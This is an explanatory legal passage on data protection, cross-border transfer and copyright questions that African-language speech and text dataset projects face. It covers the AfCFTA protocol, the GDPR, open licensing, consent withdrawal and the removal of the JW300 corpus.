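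Suppose Kenya and Nigeria have both ratified the protocol and it is in force. The Nairobi university sends Dholuo recordings to a research partner in Lagos, and the two plan to release the dataset free of charge. Neither sells anything, and the university does not do business in Nigeria. If the university is public, its recordings may also count as data held by the state. The annex would almost certainly not apply, so the university would have to meet Kenya's ordinary transfer conditions.

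The annex might still cover one part of the project. If the university pays a commercial firm in Lagos to transcribe the audio, it is buying a service across a border, and the firm is doing business in Kenya. The annex could then cover the files sent to the firm, but not the same files sent to the research partner. The exclusion for state data could still exclude the files sent to the firm.

A private company in Nairobi that sells Kiswahili recordings to a Lagos firm building a call-centre assistant has a much stronger case. The sale is clearly trade, and the annex on rules of origin lists sound recordings and texts produced for sale among the digital products the protocol covers. The seller might have to show that one online sale amounts to doing business "in the territory" of Nigeria, but the buyer could make the same argument about its business in Kenya.

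The annex covers transfers only between countries that have joined the protocol, so it would not cover sending data to a buyer in the United States. This is a serious limit for language data, since many funders, cloud hosts and model developers are outside Africa.

### Free flow and its exceptions

Article 16 of the annex sets the main rule, that a state must not restrict transfers for digital trade by a person of another member country. It defines restrictions to include any temporary or permanent prohibition, condition or limitation. Under this definition, Kenya's demand for proof of safeguards and Côte d'Ivoire's requirement for prior authorisation would both be restrictions, and each government would need an exception to keep its rule.

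The exceptions are broad. Article 24 lets a state depart from the annex for legitimate public policy objectives, which include security, public order, public morals and public health. The list is open, so a government could argue that control over its national languages also qualifies. Article 23 limits all the exceptions. A restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as disguised protection for local business or go further than its purpose requires. A ban on exporting every recording in a national language would have difficulty meeting that last condition.

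Article 25 lets a state restrict transfers to a country that has no data protection law and does not provide the principles and rights in articles 5 to 14. It is less clear whether a state can restrict transfers to a country that has a law but lacks, for example, the right to move one's data to another provider. Article 16(4) suggests that the destination needs both a law and all the listed standards before the sending country has to allow the transfer.

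Article 26 is the article that would apply to speech projects most often, because it covers sensitive personal data. The annex defines such data to include biometric data, data on ethnic origin, health and finances, and any other personal data whose release would harm someone. A set of recordings with dialect labels and conversations about illness would qualify even if the voices were not biometric data.

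Article 26(1) allows a state to restrict transfers of sensitive data, but article 26(3) requires it to allow a transfer if the person has consented. Kenya's section 49 requires both consent and safeguards, so a company could argue that Kenya was demanding too much. Kenya could answer that, under article 26(4), states are expected to have security procedures for these transfers, provided the procedures are reasonable and predictable. On the most sensible reading, Kenya could not refuse a transfer that the speaker had agreed to, but it could insist on reasonable security.

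Article 22 of the protocol bars a state from requiring businesses from other member countries to use local servers as a condition of digital trade, again with a public policy exception. Rwanda's storage rule would need a justification under that exception, as would the similar clause in Ghana's 2025 Bill if it became law.

A company that thought a restriction was unlawful could not bring a case under the annex, because only states can use its dispute procedure. The Nairobi seller would have to persuade the Kenyan or Nigerian government to raise the matter, which a small data company is unlikely to manage before its contract ends.

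### Sharing with third parties

The annex is meant to free data flows, but article 13 could make sharing harder. It requires states to forbid a business from disclosing personal data to a third party unless the business has notified the person beforehand and has consent from that person or the data protection authority. The main alternative to consent is that the disclosure is necessary for the person's own contract, though notice is still required. Disclosures required by law are also exempt.

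"Third party" means anyone other than the person the data is about. Read literally, the definition includes a cloud host and a transcription firm, which most data protection laws treat as processors acting for the controller. Article 13 also leaves out the grounds of legitimate interests and research, which Kenya's Act accepts. A Nairobi company that now relies on a processor contract might therefore need consent from each speaker or from the regulator before sending audio to a transcriber.

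The recipient needs further consent from the speaker or the authority before passing the data on. If the Lagos buyer wants to supply another company, the original consent form has to cover resale. An open release would be harder still, because a CC BY licence lets anyone who downloads the files share them again. A company could solve part of this problem by naming the buyer and likely later recipients when it explains the recording to the speaker.

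Another annex applies article 13 to artificial intelligence and machine learning used in digital trade. States could soften the rule in national law, for example by treating a processor as part of the controller's own operation. Article 13 does not expressly permit this, so the first national laws to adopt the article will be important.

### Does the annex give African researchers access to data?

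Article 22(d) requires states to promote data sharing through open data standards. The stated aim is to help "African researchers, innovators, and entrepreneurs" gain access to non-personal data and "certain categories of personal data". The standards must respect anonymity, privacy and security.

This article places a duty on governments, and that duty concerns standards rather than particular datasets, so a researcher in Kigali could not use it to demand recordings from a company in Nairobi. The article also does not specify which categories of personal data it means. Coded speech held in a secure research archive might be one, but each state could decide otherwise.

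The most likely use of article 22(d) is in policy. A ministry could cite it to justify funding a shared archive or requiring common formats for publicly funded language datasets. Article 23 of the protocol similarly says states should try to collaborate with researchers on data-sharing projects and, where relevant, to test them under a regulator's supervision.

Government text is a more promising source. Article 39 of the protocol requires states, "to the extent possible", to publish open government information in a machine-readable, reusable form. Parliamentary debates and health leaflets in Setswana or Hausa could help a translation project without involving new speakers. But the definition of open government information covers only non-proprietary information, so copyright could still prevent reuse.

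### When does the GDPR reach African language data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Unlike the AfCFTA protocol, it places duties directly on organisations. It can protect a farmer who has never left Kisumu, because whether it applies does not depend on the speaker's nationality or where they live.

Under article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of a controller's or processor's establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. An establishment can be a head office or a smaller stable operation. A French organisation that leads a LINGUA Africa project must therefore follow the GDPR when it records speakers in Senegal. It must also follow Senegalese law, which the GDPR does not replace.

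If the Nairobi university stores its recordings with a European cloud host, the GDPR applies to the host as a processor, so the host must keep the files secure and have a proper contract with the university. The GDPR does not apply to the university merely because it chose a European host. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, takes this position in its guidelines on the law's territorial reach.

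Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers organisations without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. This can matter to projects that recruit through diaspora networks, as Mutisya and colleagues did. An app that follows a Dholuo speaker's location and habits in Berlin for months is probably monitoring, while a single recording session probably isn't. If the app also offers the speaker a service, such as language lessons, the project may come under the GDPR for that reason too.

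| Situation | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| A Dutch university and a Nairobi university choose the prompts and speakers together | Yes, to the Dutch university as joint controller; the Nairobi university needs its own link to the EU |
| A Nairobi university stores its files with an Irish cloud company | Yes, to the cloud company as processor |
| A German foundation pays for a project but makes no decisions about personal data | Probably not |
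| A Kenyan company tracks how app users in France speak over several months | Probably, because it monitors people in the EU |
| A Lagos company with no EU office or users buys recordings made in Kenya | No |

The foundation might become a controller if it chooses which speakers to record and what to publish about them, though requiring an open licence does not clearly make a funder a controller. European funders should therefore state in the grant agreement which decisions they leave to the project.

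A European controller's language labels could also count as sensitive data. The GDPR treats data revealing ethnic origin as sensitive, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data from which someone can infer sensitive facts. The case concerned sexual orientation, but the same reasoning could apply to a label such as "mother tongue: Maasai". GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with Kenya's limit of KSh 5 million.

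### Why can it be hard to send recordings back to Africa?

Once the GDPR applies to the European organisation that holds the recordings, its transfer rules apply when the files leave the EU, even if the data originally came from outside the EU. For example, a Dutch university that received recordings of Kenyan Dholuo speakers from a Kenyan partner in Nairobi needs a legal basis under chapter V of the GDPR to send them back.

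The two legal systems also define transfers differently. If contributors in Kisumu upload their voices directly to the Dutch university, Kenya's regulator treats that as a transfer from Kenya, but European guidance does not consider it a transfer under the GDPR because the speakers are sending their own data. If the university later gives a Nairobi partner access to those files, that is a transfer under the GDPR.

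The European Commission's standard contractual clauses of 2021 solve most of the problem. One of their four versions covers a European processor returning data to a controller outside the EU, and its duties are relatively light. If the processor has not added European personal data of its own, it generally does not have to assess how Kenyan law might affect the clauses. A university using an Irish cloud company should check that its contract includes this version.

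Returning data from a European controller takes more work. The Dutch university and its Kenyan partner would use the version for two controllers and assess whether Kenyan law, including government powers to demand data, could stop the partner from keeping its promises. The partner may have no lawyer to help. A university with partners in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa would have to repeat the assessment for each country.

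Explicit consent is only an exception under the GDPR too, so it does not suit routine sharing.

The partners should sign the clauses before the first recording leaves Kenya. Otherwise the European partner could hold the only complete archive and have no lawful way to return it when the grant ends. Keeping a full copy in Nairobi avoids that risk, but the partners would still need the clauses for any personal data the Dutch team adds, such as corrected transcripts.

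A project can reduce the problem further by giving the European partner less data. If the Dutch researchers need only pronunciation statistics, the Nairobi team can calculate them and send totals that identify nobody. If they need the audio, they could work with it on a server in Kenya. Their access would still be a transfer under Kenyan law, and the GDPR would still apply to their processing, but the main archive would remain under the Kenyan university's control.

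### The Kenya-EU adequacy talks

An EU adequacy decision would remove the need for standard clauses when a European organisation sends personal data to Kenya. In May 2024, Kenya became the first African country to open talks on one with the European Commission, and the talks were still under way in 2025. Talks have no legal effect on transfers, so a European partner should use the clauses unless Kenya appears on the Commission's published list of adequate countries.

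To reach a decision, the Commission must find that Kenya protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It examines the text of the law, the regulator's independence and powers, people's access to courts, and the limits on government surveillance. The European Data Protection Board then gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft. The Worldcoin judgment could help Kenya's case by showing that its courts enforce the Act against foreign companies.

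If the European Commission recognised Kenya as adequate, the Nairobi university would still have to follow Kenya's own Act when sending recordings to the Netherlands. The decision also would not cover the project's partners in Lagos, Kigali and Johannesburg. If they received the recordings through Nairobi, Kenya's rules on onward transfers would apply, and the Commission would examine those rules before making its decision.

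## Can personal data be published as an open dataset?

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa do not forbid teams to publish personal data, but open release conflicts with four duties in their data protection acts. Unlike a foreign partner bound by a contract, anyone who downloads an open dataset can use it for any purpose and keep it indefinitely, and the publisher rarely learns who they are.

| Duty | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | Effect of open release |
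|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a stated purpose | s. 25(c) | s. 24(1)(b) | ss. 13, 15 | Anyone may use the files for anything the licence allows |
| Keep data no longer than necessary | s. 39 | s. 24(1)(d) | s. 14 | Copies have no expiry date |
| Tell people who will receive their data | s. 29 | s. 27 | s. 18 | The publisher cannot name the downloaders |
| Let people withdraw consent | s. 32 | s. 35 | s. 11(2) | The publisher cannot recall copies |

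The time limit is the easiest requirement to meet, because Kenya and South Africa both let researchers keep data for longer. Naming recipients is harder. Nigeria and South Africa allow a notice to name a category of recipients, so it could say "anyone in the world", but that tells a speaker little about what will happen to her recording. Kenya's section 29 also requires details of the safeguards, which an open download does not have.

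A team can try to resolve the conflict over purpose by naming publication as the purpose for which it collects the data. If a speaker understands and accepts that, the team is probably using the data as it said it would. But each organisation that downloads the files will have its own purpose, and the team cannot check whether that purpose is lawful. The hardest duty to meet is honouring a speaker's withdrawal of consent.

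### What does a Creative Commons licence settle?

CC BY 4.0 grants permission under copyright, but under section 2(b)(1) it does not cover privacy, publicity or similar personal rights. The licensor only agrees not to assert any such rights of its own that would prevent the licensed use. A downloader may copy a farmer's recording without infringing the Nairobi university's copyright, but still needs a legal ground, such as her consent or a legitimate interest, to process her voice.

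CC0 goes further. Okorie and Marivate describe it as a way for owners to give up copyright and database rights so that a work is as close as possible to the public domain. Under its terms, owners also waive privacy and publicity rights in their image or likeness, and disclaim responsibility for clearing anyone else's. A contributor who applied CC0 to her own recording might give up some of her privacy and publicity rights, but she would probably keep her statutory right to withdraw consent, since the waiver works only as far as the law permits.

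A speaker can withdraw consent at any time, but a CC BY licence is irrevocable. After a withdrawal, someone who has downloaded the dataset could still have copyright permission to use the recording but no remaining legal ground for keeping it.

### Is a public download a cross-border transfer?

Anyone who publishes personal data as an open dataset needs a legal basis for sending it to every country where someone might access it. The best-known ruling on this question is European. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues that included phone numbers, hobbies and one woman's foot injury. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor (about €450), partly for transferring data abroad without authorisation.

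In its *Judgment of the Court of 6 November 2003* (Lindqvist), the European Court of Justice held that Bodil Lindqvist had not transferred personal data abroad by loading pages containing it onto a site whose host was established in the EU. The European Commission and Sweden had argued that making the data accessible abroad was enough to count as a transfer. Britain had replied that a transfer means sending data from one place and person to another.

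The judges gave three main reasons. First, visitors had to look for the pages, which did not send the information to anyone automatically. Second, the 1995 directive then in force had no rules for the internet, so its drafters could not be presumed to have meant "transfer" to cover such an upload. Third, if every upload were a transfer, it would be a transfer to every country with internet access. If even one of those countries lacked adequate protection, EU members would have to keep all personal data off the web.

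This ruling is of limited help to publishers of open datasets. The court considered only an individual in Lindqvist's position and did not rule on what hosting companies do. It also held that publishing her pages was processing under the directive, that the exemption for household activities did not cover a public website, and that the foot injury was health data. So even where a public download is not a transfer, the rest of data protection law applies.

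European authorities have since defined transfers more broadly. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) define a transfer as an organisation subject to the GDPR sending data, or otherwise making it available, to another controller or processor outside the EU. Examples include creating an account for someone or accepting a request for remote access. The guidelines cite Lindqvist in a footnote as a ruling on the old directive but do not address whether it still holds. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar approach in *Are we making a restricted transfer*, which treats access to the information by an organisation abroad as a transfer.

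The EU General Court's *Bindl v Commission* (2025) applied a similar three-part test under the parallel law for EU institutions, and counted private individuals as possible recipients. The European Commission had put a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a login page. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-354/22* (2025), the link created the conditions for sending a visitor's IP address to Meta in the United States, and the Commission had to pay damages. This supports the view that someone who sets up a download can be responsible for the resulting transfer. But Meta was a single known recipient, whereas anyone can download an open dataset. The visitor has appealed against part of the judgment (European Court of Justice, *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl*, 2025).

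Based on the EDPB's examples, approving a request for a restricted dataset is clearly a transfer, but it is less certain whether offering a file to anyone without requiring a login is one. Restricted access therefore triggers the transfer rules more clearly, even though it protects speakers better.

The African acts use different words, and the consequences also differ if a public download counts.

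| Law | Key words | What an open release of sensitive data would need |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, ss. 48–49 | "transfer personal data to another country" | Consent and confirmed safeguards |
| Nigeria, ss. 41 and 43 | "transfer or permit personal data to be transferred" | Consent from someone who knows the risks |
| South Africa, ss. 57 and 72 | "to a third party who is in a foreign country" | Consent, and probably the regulator's prior authorisation |

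The wording of the statutes supports a good argument that publication is not a transfer. South Africa's section 72 and Nigeria's section 41 refer to the law or agreement that binds the recipient, which nobody can identify for the general public. Kenya's and South Africa's definitions of processing include making data available, so the drafters could have used that phrase in the transfer sections but did not. The practical objection in Lindqvist also applies, because if publication were a transfer, every university staff page would be an export.

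There are also arguments against the narrow reading. Parliaments passed these acts between 2013 and 2023, so a court would be unlikely to find that they had not foreseen the web. Section 48 of Kenya's act mentions a country but no recipient, and Nigeria's wording covers someone who permits a transfer. Kenya's regulator reportedly counts access from abroad as a transfer. The narrow reading would also, oddly, require a team to have safeguards when sending recordings to one company in Texas but not when offering them to every company there.

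No African court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether making personal data available for public download counts as a cross-border transfer. The argument that it does not is more convincing in South Africa, where the Act requires an identifiable third party. The question is more open in Kenya, and the answer matters more there. If public download is a transfer under Kenyan law, a team could hardly ever publish sensitive recordings openly, even with full consent, because it cannot confirm safeguards for unknown recipients. A Kenyan team should ask the regulator before promising a funder an open release.

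Uploading personal data to a foreign host is a transfer under any interpretation of the rules, because the host is a known recipient. A team that publishes on several foreign hosts, as Marivate and colleagues did with Swivuriso, needs a legal basis for sending the files to each one.

### One withdrawal request after release

Suppose the widowed farmer in the example project phones the Nairobi university a year after release, gives her speaker code and asks it to remove her recordings. Kenya's General Regulations give the university 14 days to respond. They also let a controller refuse if erasure would seriously impair research, but removing one of 250 Kenyan speakers is unlikely to do that.

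The university can start with its own copies, including backups and files held by transcribers and partners. If speakers recorded through a messaging app, as NaijaS2ST speakers did on Telegram for Maltais and colleagues, copies may also remain in chats long after the team has moved the files elsewhere.

Next, the university has to delete the file from the original host. GitHub and Hugging Face keep earlier versions of a dataset, so the university has to remove the file from the version history as well as the current version. On Zenodo, a research archive, a corrected version does not replace the old one, so the university would have to ask Zenodo to take the old record down. These sites keep old versions so that researchers can cite and recheck the exact data they used.

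The university can remove personal data from mirrors it runs. If someone else has re-uploaded the dataset, the university can ask for the data to be removed, but it cannot use a copyright complaint against a mirror that gives proper credit, because CC BY permits redistribution and the university cannot revoke the licence. To force removal, it would have to rely on data protection law, which a host abroad may not recognise.

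A publisher has little control over copies that have already been downloaded. Okorie and Marivate report that KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan language data, had over 500,000 downloads by 2024. Many of these may be automatic or repeated, but no publisher could contact everyone who downloaded a dataset that many times. Section 40 of Kenya's Act requires a controller to take reasonable steps to inform third parties with whom it has shared data for processing. For an open dataset, those steps may amount to a public notice.

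A withdrawal notice can work if downloaders keep good records. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes how C-elo Labs trained speech recognisers on African Next Voices recordings in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. The company keeps its own copies in cloud storage and does not redistribute them. It preserves the raw data, including clips it left out of training, so a recording can remain there even if no model uses it. It also keeps file names and, where available, speaker identifiers, so it could probably find withdrawn clips if someone sent it a list. To remove them, it would have to rebuild the archives it packs the audio into.

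The publisher therefore needs a permanent removal list to notify users and to keep the clips out of later versions. The list should contain only file codes, but anyone with an old copy can still use it to see which speaker wanted to leave.

Removal can also affect research results. Swivuriso's public Tshivenda test set has only five speakers. If one withdrew, researchers could no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. NaijaS2ST would be less affected because three people read each sentence, so two recordings of it would remain if one reader withdrew. None of these steps changes a model already trained on the clips.

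### Why publish openly at all?

Open data lets outsiders check for mistakes instead of having to trust the published figures. Gatere checked the Kenyan recordings and found that about a tenth of the Dholuo training rows had no transcript. The Kalenjin validation file, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, also contained rows from the test set, which should be kept for the final evaluation. This kind of overlap can make a recogniser look better than it is, and one of Gatere's own models had already used the mixed file.

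Open publication also lets researchers compare datasets. Marivate and colleagues trained one speech recogniser on Swivuriso and another on NCHLT, an older open corpus of people reading aloud in South African languages. The NCHLT model had a word error rate of 14% on its own test data but 71% on Swivuriso. The Swivuriso model had error rates of 24% on its own test data and 29% on NCHLT. The corpora differ in several ways, so the spontaneous speech in Swivuriso doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that a team that releases only scripted recordings could leave developers with recognisers that fail in ordinary use.

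Teams with little money gain the most from open release. Marivate and colleagues point out that many researchers, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to obtain restricted datasets. Unlike a well-funded company, a student in Kisumu probably can't commission new recordings instead. Owners can also revoke access that depends on their permission. Okorie and Marivate describe how the copyright holder of JW300, a set of religious texts in over 300 languages, withdrew it from public use, with a major effect on African language research.

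Public funders have another reason to favour openness, since taxpayers should not have to pay twice for the same data. But their rules usually allow exceptions for privacy. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme, for example, asks for research data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Okorie and Marivate argue that funders should serve the public good by encouraging responsible data practices. A team whose grant requires CC BY should ask for an exception before recording starts, because it will find it much harder to negotiate once it has promised the audio.

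### Five ways to release the data

A team has several choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can release text without voices, as was done with MAFAND, a set of translated news sentences that Maltais and colleagues later used. It can also keep the files and let approved people work on them in a secure environment. DataFirst, a data service at the University of Cape Town, does this with confidential survey data, and the same approach could work for speech.

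| Method | Real example | Protection for speakers | Cost to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audio under an open licence | Swivuriso | Codes in place of names | Almost none |
| Text only | MAFAND, although its text comes from news | Hides the voice, but not revealing content | No use for training speech recognition or synthetic voices |
| Altered voices | No established African-language dataset | Partial, and weaker against a skilled attacker | More recognition errors; tone and accent may change |
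| Gated access with terms | AfriVoices-KE | Known users who accept limits | Forms, delays and possible refusals |
| Secure environment | DataFirst, for survey data | Raw files stay with the host | Approval, supervision and computing on the host's machines |

Gated access is often the best compromise for recordings of spontaneous speech. The publisher knows who has the files, can require them to delete withdrawn clips and can have foreign users sign transfer terms. But the licence must not undermine these controls. AfriVoices-KE combines a request form with CC BY 4.0, which allows redistribution. Anyone who gets the files from an approved user receives the copyright permission directly from the publisher without signing the form. A data use agreement that bans redistribution would close this gap, but the dataset would no longer be open.

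A dataset with gated access needs someone to handle requests. If the project ends and nobody answers them, new users can't get the data. A university library or national archive is therefore a safer choice to manage access than a team on a three-year grant.

Secure environments offer the most control but are the most expensive option. The host would have to provide powerful processors for training a speech recogniser and check each finished model before releasing it. Testing a model costs much less. Marivate and colleagues hold back 5% of Swivuriso as a private test set for shared competitions and public rankings, to keep the rankings fair. A team could use the same arrangement to score outsiders' models on sensitive speech without releasing any recordings.

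A team could also combine these methods within one dataset by publishing neutral scripted sentences openly, if the readers agree, and restricting access to personal stories and detailed speaker profiles. Letting contributors refuse publication may reduce accuracy less than funders fear. When Marivate and colleagues increased the training audio from 150 to 250 hours, the error rate barely changed for isiZulu (23.0% to 22.8%) or Tshivenda (13.9% to 14.0%), though it fell from 17.4% to 12.7% for Xitsonga. These figures come from one short training run per amount of data, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that in some languages a project could keep two-fifths of its recordings out of the open release and still give developers a nearly as good recogniser.

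## Who holds rights in existing texts, broadcasts and stories?

A team can use existing material, such as magazines, sermons and radio archives, instead of recording new speakers, but it then has to deal with whoever owns that material. Up to three kinds of rights can restrict the same text. Copyright lets authors and publishers control copying for a fixed period. Website terms are a contract between a site's operator and the people who accept them. Laws on traditional cultural expressions (stories, songs, riddles and similar works that a community hands down) give the community rights that can last indefinitely.

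| Source | Who usually holds rights | What a team can use without copyright permission |
|---|---|---|
| Bible translation | The Bible society or publisher | Translations old enough for copyright to have expired |
| News article | The newspaper or the journalist | The facts it reports |
| Radio programme | The broadcaster, and often also scriptwriters, musicians and performers | Very little |
| Parliamentary record | Parliament, the state or nobody, depending on the country | In South Africa, political speeches |
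| Folk tale | The author of a written version; the teller and producer of a recording | The old tale itself |
| Compiled dataset | The compiler, for the selection and arrangement | Single facts and common words |

Bible recordings can carry different conditions depending on their source. *Building African Voices* (2022) describes a speech collection for synthetic voices that used recordings from open.bible and Bible.is. Open.bible publishes under CC BY-SA, so the team could release what it made from those recordings. The team had no right to redistribute the Suba recordings from Bible.is, so it used them in experiments and left them out of the public collection.

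The owners of news articles are often hard to find. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021), which describes a scheme that supported new datasets, reports that most people and organisations publishing in African languages have little or no online presence. The dataset builders asked for consent before collecting articles. If a small Chichewa newspaper doesn't reply to such a request, the team still has no permission to use its articles.

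Parliaments publish their records for everyone to read, but whether copyright restricts their reuse depends on the country. South Africa's Copyright Act 1978 removes copyright from political speeches and official legislative texts (section 12(8)), although a speaker keeps the right to publish a collection of their own speeches. Nigeria's Copyright Act 2022 excludes official legislative and administrative texts from copyright, but not compilations of them (section 3). Kenya excludes statutes and judgments but has no equally clear rule for debates. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) treats US government works as free of copyright from the start, but this is a poor guide for African records because it rests on an American statute.

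A public document may also have been written by someone other than the institution that publishes it. *ICJ-Graph* (2026), a collection of records from the International Court of Justice, notes that the parties wrote the pleadings, and that the court's rules open these to the public but do not deal with reuse. Petitions and witness statements in a parliamentary archive raise the same problem.

Different people can hold rights in versions of the same folk tale. Nobody holds copyright in the Luo legend of the warrior Luanda Magere, but a writer who retells it holds copyright in the new wording, and a storyteller who performs it usually has rights in the performance.

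### JW300: what it held and who used it

JW300 was the most important African-language text collection to disappear because of copyright. Agić and Vulić (2019), in *JW300*, described it as a parallel corpus, which pairs each sentence with its translation in another language. They built it by copying jw.org, the website of Jehovah's Witnesses. Later descriptions often call it biblical text, but on their poster for the paper Agić and Vulić say that it came mainly from two magazines, *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*

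The corpus was very large for its field. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) reports that it contained 343 languages, 1.3 million articles and about 109 million sentences. According to *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), 101 of the languages were African, and no larger source covered all the languages tested in that study. Even Hausa, the language with the least data in the study, had about 210,000 sentence pairs.

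JW300 arrived just as the Masakhane network was starting. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, report that the network grew to over 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year. Newcomers needed no research training. They followed a tutorial, trained a translation model on free online computers, and could then judge the output in their own language. With JW300, they could start training immediately instead of first spending months collecting translations. Masakhane produced benchmarks for over 30 languages, and speakers evaluated about a third of them. The network also built shared test sets from the most common sentences in JW300, and removed those sentences from the training data so that models could not memorise the answers.

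Nekoto and colleagues saw a weakness in the content of JW300, which Jehovah's Witnesses had written for missionary purposes. They did not discuss copyright in the same passage, and other researchers appear to have thought the matter settled. The poster gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", and the Twi paper describes JW300 as free for all non-commercial use. But the compilers could license only their own contribution, such as matching sentences, because the Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society of Pennsylvania owned the articles.

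### The terms, the request and the removal

Before the corpus came out, The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (2018) reminded members that the owner's website terms forbade anyone to post its articles elsewhere on the internet. The owner objected because opponents had used its publications to attract readers, others had put them in advertisements and apps, and readers could not be sure that a copy was unaltered. It also feared that courts would be less willing to stop such misuse if it let friendly users repost the material. This last reason applies equally to reposting by researchers.

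In 2023 CIPIT, the technology law centre in Nairobi, audited Masakhane's use of the JW300 corpus. According to the case study *Masakhane*, the audit found that the website's copyright notice explicitly prohibited text and data mining (copying works so that software can analyse them). Masakhane's organisers formally asked for permission, and the owner refused. The network stopped using the corpus, which halted translation projects already under way.

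OPUS, the public collection of parallel texts that had distributed JW300, also took it down. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, attributes the removal to a legal audit that confirmed a breach of the website's terms, while Okorie and Marivate attribute it to the copyright holder's decision. The two accounts are compatible, since OPUS's policy is to remove files as soon as anyone doubts its right to share them.

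Copyright and website terms both caused problems for the JW300 corpus, but copyright applies even to people who never accepted the terms. The compilers visited jw.org and may have accepted its terms, although courts don't always treat browsing a site as agreement. A student in Accra who downloaded the corpus from OPUS may never have seen the terms, but she still needed copyright permission or an exception.

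The terms can also allow some uses while forbidding those needed for a dataset. Watchtower's *Terms of Use* for its app let people download publications for personal, non-commercial purposes and send copies to others, but forbid posting the texts online and making scraping tools for distribution. A linguist may therefore keep a Dholuo magazine to read but may not publish it as training data.

### What replaced JW300?

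Masakhane and its partners moved to text they collected or commissioned. MAFAND, a set of translated news sentences, covers 21 African languages. KenCorpus did similar work in Kenya. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a project that produced 30,000 sentences each in Kidawida, Kalenjin and Dholuo in a year. The project's voice data is available under CC0.

These collections are much smaller. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that only six African languages already had public parallel news text. The existing Hausa text had been compiled in Iran, so the team added 2,767 newly translated sentences from Global Voices and the Nigerian newspaper *Premium Times* to cover West African news and subjects that Hausa speakers read about. This brought the training set to 5,865 sentences, less than 3% of what JW300 offered for Hausa.

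The original owner of a text keeps their rights when someone else commissions a translation. A translation is an adaptation, so a team that translates a newspaper article needs permission from the newspaper as well as the translator. Global Voices solves this by publishing under an open licence, but most newspapers do not use one.

### Would a research exception have covered JW300?

South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria permit some copying for research as fair dealing. The user must have a purpose the law recognises and must treat the owner fairly, for example by copying no more than the research needs.

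| Law in force | Research that qualifies | Other conditions | Exception for text and data mining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Copyright Act 1978, s. 12(1) | Research or private study by the person using the work | Closed list of purposes | No |
| Kenya, Copyright Act 2001, Second Schedule | Scientific research | Closed list; user must acknowledge the source | No |
| Nigeria, Copyright Act 2022, s. 20 | Non-commercial research and private study | Open list; courts weigh purpose, type of work, amount copied and market effect | No |

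Nigeria's rule is the most flexible, because the purposes it lists are only examples. A company could argue that analysing newspapers to build a Hausa spelling checker is fair even though the research is commercial, but the rule's express reference to non-commercial research would count against it. Kenya's wording doesn't exclude commercial research, and training a translation model could well count as scientific research. South Africa's wording is the narrowest for a shared project, because it covers research by the person who makes the copy, but not by everyone they might share it with.

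No court in the three countries appears to have decided whether any of these exceptions covers copying text to build language technology. Under these laws, a Masakhane researcher in Nairobi who copied JW300 for an experiment would have had a reasonable defence. OPUS would have had a much weaker one because it offered over a million complete articles to the public.

The *Masakhane* case study suggests that European or American law might have supported the network's research. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works they can lawfully access, and a contract cannot take that right away. The second lets anyone else mine works unless the owner has opted out, and the case study reports a German ruling that a statement in a website's terms is enough to opt out.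 American fair use is more open-ended and depends on the facts of each case. The European exceptions permit copying for analysis but not publishing the copies. A Dutch university could have trained a model on jw.org without Watch Tower's consent, but it would still have had no right to publish JW300.

### South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill

South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use, but it had not become law by late 2026. Parliament first passed the Bill in 2019, and the president sent it back in 2020. Parliament passed an amended version in 2024, which the president then referred to the Constitutional Court.

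The court ruled on 26 June 2026. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the judges unanimously accepted the new fair use rule in section 12A, finding that it justifiably limits owners' property rights. They also accepted exceptions for libraries and archives. But a majority struck down section 12D(1)–(5), which would have let educational institutions copy works on a large scale. The majority found that these subsections went further than the right to education required and could damage the textbook market. One judge, Majiedt, would have upheld them and thought the majority gave property too much weight against access to learning.

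The ruling does not change current copyright law, as SAMRO (2026), which represents music creators, told its members. In October, the campaign group Blind SA said that the minister had yet to decide what to put before Parliament (Broughton, 2026, *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries*). The group wants the Bill returned to Parliament with only the five invalid subsections removed. For now, the 1978 Act applies, along with an exception for people with disabilities that the court added in 2025.

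Fair use would help language researchers in South Africa. *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* lists research among the purposes fair use would cover and notes that the court preferred an adaptable rule to the present closed list. A company analysing isiZulu news could then argue that its use was fair, which is difficult under the current Act. Publishing the articles in full would still be hard to defend, because readers could use the dataset instead of the newspaper. The library exception wouldn't support a CC BY release either, because the exception rules out commercial use, which CC BY allows.

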